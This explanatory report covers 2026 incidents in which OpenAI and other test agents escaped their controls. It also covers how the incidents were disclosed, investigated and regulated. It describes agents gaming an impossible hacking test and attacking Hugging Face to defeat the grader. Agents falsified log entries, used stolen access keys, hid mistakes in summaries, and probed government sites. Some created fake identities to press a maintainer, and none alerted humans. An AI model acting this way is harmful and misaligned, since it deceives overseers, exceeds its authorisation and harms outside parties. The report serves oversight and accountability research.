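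OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that the company did not explain what it had known or why it had waited. OpenAI said it had seen the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepted OpenAI's distinction between a security incident and a research finding as real, but pointed out that the company had signed a European code with reporting deadlines.

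Classifying the wiki incident as a research finding had much the same effect as relabelling an intrusion a "test environment fault". At OpenAI, responders handled security incidents and contacted the victim, while research findings could wait for a later publication. Calling this a misclassification would require showing that a rule in force at the time made the wiki incident a security incident. Either way, the agents had written to somebody else's website and tried to get around its moderator, so there was an outside party to tell.

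Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). If OpenAI already knew that its agents had used the wiki, it withheld the incident when asked directly. If it learned of the incident afterwards, the refusal is less serious, though it could still have written back.

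### An e-mail to a public mailbox

The dates in the Medicare case are firmer because an OpenAI executive later discussed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported that OpenAI found the June intrusion in August, in a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. The notice therefore came 72 to 101 days after the intrusion and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found it.

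Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised both the delay and how OpenAI had given notice. On 15 October, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company "should have been a lot faster". He said the review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI systems flagged material for people to examine.

The size of the review can explain why OpenAI took until August to find the intrusion, but it does not explain the delay after that. Lehane said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred. OpenAI therefore decides when it is confident, and he did not commit to a deadline. He said that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear at once. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would satisfy both, and Wei and Heim had suggested something similar for severe incidents.

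### OpenAI's disclosure targets

On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set targets for how quickly the company should publish cases. Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will often involve third parties, go on a slower track. That track has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

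The targets are therefore tightest for incidents that affected nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face attack, the wiki and the Medicare intrusion would probably all have gone on the slow track. Such cases can justify a longer wait because the victim may need time to repair its systems, but people outside the company are also waiting for the information. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and how often it does so will matter more than the six-day target.

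OpenAI disclosed six incidents along with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gave the dates when OpenAI discovered several of them, so readers can measure the delays that the new targets are meant to shorten.

| What OpenAI reported on 16 September | Date of discovery | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to summaries of its work | 9 August | 38 |
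| Models hid mistakes in their summaries while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 69 |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission, then invented earnings figures | 25 May | 114 |
| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | 25 May | 114 |

The uploads in that last report dated from October 2025 and January 2026. Weak detection delayed disclosure of the earlier one more than slow reporting did, since it went unnoticed for about seven months and OpenAI then waited almost four more to disclose it.

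The other two reports concerned agents that shared files through public hosting services and models that used OpenAI's file store as a message board. OpenAI had already described such a message board in August, so the sixth incident, though presented as new, may have been partly disclosed before. The six did not include the Medicare intrusion, although OpenAI had notified Australia of it six days earlier. Lehane later said that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it may name them, which could explain the omission.

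ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quoted OpenAI as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited until it could publish several cases together. OpenAI also warned that the six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. For one incident, it gave a count of 27 affected summaries, which is of little use without a total to compare it with.

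The people who decide what to publish still work for OpenAI. An employee who thinks colleagues have wrongly withheld an incident can appeal to senior leadership. This may help when a middle manager is protecting a project, but senior leaders have the most to lose from a damaging report. Under Tirole's model, an appeal to a principal who prefers good news has little chance of success.

### Other developers

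Other developers besides OpenAI also reported incidents late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reported similar incidents months after they happened.

A developer that searches its old records for incidents may also miss some. If it announces three intrusions and later finds a fourth, its first count was too low but honest. It can keep readers from mistaking such a count for a total by reporting what it searched as well as what it found.

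### California's complaint

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "on information and belief". It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls on its testing while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

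Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. He says OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned activity (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company would keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI pointed to its technical report, an independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its new disclosure framework. Neither quoted version addresses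 the figure of 80 or the alleged refusal to give details.

The figure of 80 can't be used without a definition of "losing control", which could mean breaking into another company or uploading a file that should have stayed on one computer. OpenAI may not have used those words itself. By mid-September, it had publicly described nine cases: the Hugging Face attack, the wiki, the six incidents in its framework and an escape that it had disclosed on 20 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That is about a ninth of 80, but the comparison is rough because the lists may count different things and OpenAI could have published more cases before November.

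In the complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI said in its August report that its own alert on 19 July began the investigation, and that it then contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the attack by then, however, and supplied information that helped establish the link.

The alleged refusal may also have innocent explanations. Companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena, and OpenAI may have wanted to protect third parties or security details. OpenAI wrote in its August report that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, had been helping its lawyers, which can strengthen a claim of legal privilege. OpenAI still published a 37-page report, so it did not use privilege to withhold everything. A court could settle the question by comparing what OpenAI's staff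 recorded with what the company handed over.

The state is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the total would be $400,000, which would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could instead count misleading statements, for example. The injunction Bonta wants could cost OpenAI far more if it restricted how the company tests its models.

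### Commercial pressure and the other explanations

OpenAI had commercial reasons to delay bad news. It was launching Astra the week the wiki story appeared, and Financial Express described it as preparing for a stock market listing that it had since postponed. No published document shows that anyone held back an incident for either reason. Unnamed sources told Seetharaman and Satter about resistance to a wider inquiry, which is the closest thing to direct evidence, but OpenAI partly denies their account.

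Weak detection accounts for much of what went wrong before 20 July. OpenAI's monitors did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it made that estimate after learning what to look for. But poor monitoring can't explain delays that began after somebody had noticed the problem, as happened in late May and on 27 June.

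An unfinished inquiry justifies leaving out a motive or a cause, but it is a weaker reason for saying nothing, because OpenAI showed on 21 July that it could publish preliminary findings within a day. Security can also justify withholding some details. OpenAI did not name the flawed software in its first statement, and its August report left one of the outside services unnamed. But the date when staff first saw the message board would not have helped an attacker.

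OpenAI's speed follows the pattern that the deterrence condition predicts. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim had already gone public and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Others would probably have identified OpenAI within days, so it would have gained almost nothing by staying silent. In the DseWiki incident, discovery must have seemed much less likely, because few people read the wiki and a moderator was deleting the evidence.

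Severity could also explain this pattern, since the Hugging Face attack was the worst of the three and the most urgent to contain. The Medicare intrusion is some evidence against that explanation, because it involved non-public government files, a serious matter, and the notice still took at least ten days. The six incidents of 16 September are evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them. But by then the wiki story had given OpenAI a reason to show that it could be open.

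OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out does not show which of these explanations is right, because its rivals had the same trouble monitoring their agents and were competing for the same customers. The most useful evidence would be OpenAI's internal records from August, showing when a reviewer first flagged the Australian files, who received the finding, and what they were waiting for before someone sent the e-mail.

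## Outside checks on the 2026 AI incidents

In the summer of 2026, three researchers from outside OpenAI read its internal records of the Hugging Face attack, which few outsiders have seen. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Other outsiders used public web records to work out what AI agents had done, and a British government institute reported on an incident in its own tests.

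An independent investigation, strictly defined, is an inquiry into one incident by people whose pay, access and publication do not depend on the body they are investigating. The METR and Redwood inquiry nearly met this standard for pay, but OpenAI controlled the researchers' access and could cut what they published.

### The terms of the inquiry

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) disclose that they took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. Free use is a weaker incentive than a fee because it can't cover living expenses, but the researchers could not have got through the material without it. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work. It raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute between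 the first visit and the last.

On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test had contributed. Six of the seven resembled questions on a list METR had already published for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The agreed questions left out three topics on METR's list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour.

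OpenAI also chose the period the researchers examined, 26 June to 13 July. It told them that a model first gained administrator access to OpenAI's file store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The records they read supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards that agents had been using since May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

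The terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its safeguards and its planned remedies, which is a more serious gap for anyone judging the company's honesty. The security alert of 27 June fell within the period the researchers reviewed, but it was not their job to find out who had seen it or why the test had continued. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, although OpenAI read several drafts of theirs. Readers therefore have two accounts of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

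OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, also had the right to redact the researchers' published report. The researchers could describe the general terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' recorded reasoning more than 100 times. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim quotations, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

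The researchers state on the report's first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This limits the damage that redaction could do. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important finding, the researchers could have refused to make the statement, and readers would have noticed its absence.

But the declaration covers only the researchers' own conclusions. One acknowledged redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model in the attack. This was commercially sensitive because OpenAI had assured the public that the model was a research prototype it never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues repeat that assurance as something OpenAI told them. Their review did not cover whether the model might have contributed to products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for other models.

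### What the inquiry added

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board, which is no more than 6% if the total was at least 20,000. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active when the attack began and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% soon took part.

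The inquiry also found that the trouble began with impossible tasks in the test, called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, and agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a method that worked for every task.

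The agents did not simply submit the strings. In their recorded reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that had obtained its string in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to defeat this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

The researchers' analysis adds detail to OpenAI's correction, which withdrew its early claim that the agents were after the test's solutions. The researchers had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' logs. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or logs for about 30%. If those figures are roughly right, OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete rather than baseless, which supports the view that the error was honest.

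Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task; one wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Some thought the attack unethical. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did, so OpenAI could not have relied on its agents to report one another.

### How later visits widened the data

The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and what they could establish changed each time.

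| Visit | Data | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more and 1.2 million entries from the message board | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | The agents' reasoning was clearer, but most of the activity in the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | Nearly complete for the chosen dates, and the first evidence of falsified logs |

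The researchers found the gap on their second visit, when they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, which confirmed the gap.

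During the third visit, they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the larger set, though some of the matches were only probable. They concluded that these agents had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity in the period. That is a fair reading, but one miss in 100 is also consistent with a true share of about 95%.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as how many it supplied. It had compiled the early set by searching for signs of intrusion, so anyone reading only that set would have seen plenty of hacking and less of the planning behind it. For the last visit, OpenAI followed a simple rule that left it much less room to choose: it supplied every transcript from the test and period that mentioned the board's address.

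OpenAI's behaviour is mixed evidence about its candour. It repeated a test that made its own data look inadequate, and then provided better data. But the researchers had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, and had offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take too long, then handed over most of what they needed less than two weeks later. A report based on the first two visits would have missed the falsified logs and misdescribed how the agents were organised. Until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, when it was part of an agent's name.

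### Using AI to read the logs

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than the three researchers could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The research prototype had powered nearly all the rest, but OpenAI had deactivated it, so the researchers could not question it or rerun its tasks.

Sol produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the explanations of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second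 review, Sol suggested that the first summary might have overstated the seriousness of the submission, since other agents on the board had approved.

Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, and Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". The researchers found no case of Sol lying to them but could not rule it out. Another company's model might not have had the same tendencies as Sol, but using one would have meant sending it logs that the researchers could read only in OpenAI's offices.

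Some of the logs were also false, because agents had learned to make a log record one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" and printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. A more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. The message board might also have been altered, though the researchers thought this unlikely. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it.

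Automatic logging offers less protection against distortion when the subject of the inquiry can reach the machine.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The order of events is probably the most reliable, because Hugging Face kept its own records and published a timeline. The number of agents in the attack depends on Sol's classifications, but a moderate error would not change the overall account. The figures on motive are less reliable, since Sol produced them from ambiguous reasoning and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully.

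### The next invitation

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They add that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they stand by their substantive claims.

Wanting future access puts pressure on investigators even when no one gives them orders or pays them. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to be hired again had a similar reason to be lenient. The METR and Redwood researchers had a better motive, since they wanted access partly so that the public would learn more. But that motive may be harder to remove, because METR could refuse a company's money, as it did, but cannot investigate without access.

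The footnote is not evidence that any statement in the report is false. The most likely effect would be on wording. The researchers changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers of the final text cannot tell whether those changes made it clearer or only softened it. Softer wording could mislead readers even if every sentence were true, as it could have at Central Command. Anyone who could compare the six versions the researchers sent OpenAI between 1 and 21 August would see whether the edits consistently favoured the company.

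Few people with a stake in what they report admit to a bias of this kind, and the admission makes the researchers more believable. Readers also learn from it which way to adjust for the bias, though not by how much.

### The critics' case and the researchers' own view

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders and described the three investigators as among the most respected people in their field. But they objected that a company with so much at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", and would also decide what to do about the findings. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons for the limits, but thought OpenAI should not have set them itself.

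Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's colleague, told the New York Times that the inquiry had covered only a small part of the affair and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. Longer visits by the researchers would not have met this objection, because the break-in fell outside the agreed dates.

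Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected intellectual property as a reason for restricting access. She pointed out that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property, yet outsiders can get access. Her comparison is persuasive as an argument for letting investigators see the material. It less clearly settles what they should publish, since an inspector can read a confidential design without publishing it.

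The researchers did not claim to have covered everything. In their report, which came out before these criticisms, they wrote that bringing in outsiders during an investigation is valuable, and that OpenAI's staff had answered their questions and collected more data when asked. They called the exercise an excellent precedent. An OpenAI spokesperson called it an important one and promised to improve how the company supports such investigations. But in a post that Jackson and Ford quote, Cotra agreed with the critics' main point, that nobody should have to rely on companies to share data or bring in investigators voluntarily.

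The two sides disagree partly because they compare the inquiry with different things. It compares well with relying on OpenAI's word alone, which was the alternative available in August, but poorly with an air accident investigation, in which the airline does not choose the dates.

### Evidence that OpenAI did not control

Outside researchers found some of what the inquiry's scope had left out. Those who uncovered the agents' use of DseWiki had only public records. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, they published about 18,000 posts and invited others to analyse them. They acknowledged that they could see only what the agents had written on the wiki, while OpenAI held the reasoning behind it. Parts of the record were also permanently lost because the wiki had not kept the shortest edits.

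The published data helped outside researchers trace agents to 12 more websites within days, with signs of activity both before and after the period in the original report, according to Fortune (2026). One of the researchers, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had searched the web for other people's exposed access keys and had used some to collect public crime statistics from an FBI site.

The largest public dataset came from Transluce, an AI research organisation. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a security service that opens web addresses for users and publishes a record of each result. An agent that could not reach a site directly could ask the service to open it, and each request left a record that OpenAI could not edit. Transluce published tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from agents.

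The records show activity of this kind on 6 March 2026, about two months before the earliest previously known case and 16 weeks before the period OpenAI set for METR and Redwood. An agent looking for Thai statistics on drug enforcement requested them directly, then through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Cable and colleagues also found similar requests from November 2025, but were less sure that the same agents had made them. The most recent requests dated from 16 September, so the behaviour may have continued after OpenAI published its report.

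The dataset therefore bears on whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, a question the METR and Redwood inquiry had excluded. In May and June, agents tried to exploit security flaws at the University of New Mexico's digital library, at Data USA, which provides public statistics, and at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents were looking up data and turned to hacking when ordinary requests failed. None had been given a hacking task, so OpenAI could not attribute their behaviour to a test that rewarded break-ins, as it could with some of the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack.

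Public records are weaker evidence of who was responsible. The service did not record which company built each agent, so Cable and colleagues compared the agents' targets, methods and timing with those of the agents on DseWiki, which OpenAI had confirmed were its own. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the method seen on 6 March and sought data from many of the same sources as the DseWiki agents. These requests and the activity on the wiki also dropped sharply on the same day. From this evidence, Cable and colleagues linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI's agents, but not the one in New Mexico.

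Outsiders can also underestimate how serious an incident was. Transluce saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, although it warned that agents could have used private scans or other routes. On the day it published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. Transluce thought this probably overlapped with the attempt it had found. If so, the public traces showed the failed attempts but not the successful one, in which an agent reached files that were not public. Only OpenAI or the Australian government could have supplied the missing information.

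A week later, Transluce combined its dataset with records from a Portuguese web archive. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, it reported two crude, failed hacking attempts, one on an American education database and one on Canada's national archives. It also reported aggressive probing of many other American government sites, including those of the White House and the Justice Department. It had found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information.

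Transluce's method is hard for a developer to obstruct, but it depends on agents using services that happen to publish their records. It can show that an incident occurred but not how many runs passed without one. Anyone can check its conclusions because the data are public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check conclusions drawn from the transcripts that METR and Redwood read.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

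The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, published the number of runs, a figure the other accounts lacked. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately gives the models access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to find out what they can do. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. The investigation that followed found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

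Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that some agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm outside its tests. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) credits the maintainer, who refused the code, with preventing harm in that case.

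Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions would lie between roughly 4% and 15%. OpenAI reported 27 affected summaries without a total, so readers cannot calculate a similar rate. The 8% rate comes from only two difficult hacking challenges with some safeguards turned off, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave for ordinary customers. The split of 17 to two does not show that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model unless the two models had similar numbers of runs.

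Because the known incidents are a selection, Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that working out how often such incidents occur will require more government testing, or disclosures by developers that give the number of runs as well as the number of events. A government tester can publish these figures and has less reason than the developer to make a model look good.

In this incident, however, AISI was also reporting on itself. It had designed the tests, supplied the internet connection and failed to stop the agents for up to three days, so it had a reputation to protect. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it ran the investigation itself. The runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so AISI had some warning of what such agents might do. But according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*,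 AISI reported that the incident was more severe than it had anticipated.

Word choice could also matter. AISI called the event "unsanctioned agent behaviour", which directs attention to the models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions of the event are fair, but AISI's places less blame on the institute.

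AISI's conduct otherwise counts in its favour. It published within about a week of noticing the transfers, and its 35-page technical report listed five factors that might have contributed. According to Out-Law, these included the disabled safeguards, the internet access, and the fact that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Without such instructions, somebody at AISI had to decide afterwards which actions counted as unsanctioned, which makes the count of 19 less certain. An outsider applying a different rule to the same logs might have reached a different number.

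### Who controlled each check

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot to give outside researchers access. Its value as a check will depend on who chooses the researchers and their questions, and on whether they can publish without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI can also end the pilot, so Cotra's objection to relying on voluntary access still applies.

Transluce was the most independent of the body it was investigating, but it had the least insight into what had happened inside OpenAI. AISI fully controlled its records and was the most likely to be harmed by them.

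| Check | Who chose the scope | Who held the data | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI | Not OpenAI, apart from about $400,000 in credits | The researchers, subject to OpenAI's redaction right |
| Transluce | The researchers | Public web services, and the researchers released a copy | Presumably the researchers' own organisations | The researchers |
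| AISI's report on its own tests | AISI | AISI | The British government | AISI, which is part of a government department |

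## What AI law requires developers to report

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access voluntarily, but some incident reporting is compulsory. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report their most serious incidents to a public body. These laws probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, though that depends on a few words in their definitions.

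### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

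The governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. The governor had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators won the stricter terms, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The starting point matters because a company can investigate for weeks before it says it has discovered an incident. OpenAI's practice is to contact affected organisations once it is confident of an incident, which would often be too late to meet New York's deadline.

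Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, companies have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, as in New York.

The EU's AI Act has two separate incident-reporting duties. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. Sidhu and colleagues give its deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main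 duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 currently applies to little. Even without the delay, it would not have covered a hacking test on a research prototype.

| Law | Start of the reporting duty | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
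| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

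The American reports can be very short. A company has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The forms in all three states must also cover whether the company was using the model internally. None of the acts requires the number of runs, so an agency could not work out how often such incidents occur. A company that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to, even if the first version was wrong.

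American penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the acts set no penalty if they don't. The penalties are low even for large companies. Under the deterrence condition, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a $1 million penalty makes disclosure cheaper than concealment only if disclosing the incident would cost less than about $111,000. A $3 million penalty raises that limit to about $333,000. The European maximum, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes, could deter far more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a €600 million penalty, enough to make disclosure cheaper for incidents that would cost up to about €67 million to disclose.

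### Who checks the reports

Officials in California and New York must review the reports they receive, but neither state's act gives them a specific power to inspect a developer's logs. An attorney general can investigate, as California's did with OpenAI, but has to suspect something first. New York's legislators considered requiring outside auditors but dropped the idea, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

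Illinois kept an audit requirement. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's section on safety frameworks and public statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which gives the auditor a reason to examine that procedure.

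The drafters may have intended the audit to cover more, since another clause lets a company follow a federal standard instead only if that standard requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least equivalent to the act's. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat originally did, though the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer can also stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents.

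The AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But it still has to know there is something to investigate.

### The Hugging Face attack under the American definition

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July 2026. New York adopted SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and a pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same wording.

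The definition relies on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

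| Type of critical safety incident | Facts of the Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury | No known injury | No |
| Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An unsupervised cyberattack, with no known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | Probably not |
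| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no known injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped an offline test and falsified some log entries | Arguable |

Whether an incident is of the second type depends on the word "materialization". People would normally say that a risk of 50 deaths has materialised when about 50 people die. But the act sets no minimum for the harm, so a state could argue that any damage counts if it came from a risk of catastrophe. That reading would make many minor hacking incidents reportable. This is hard to reconcile with the neighbouring clauses, which require death or injury.

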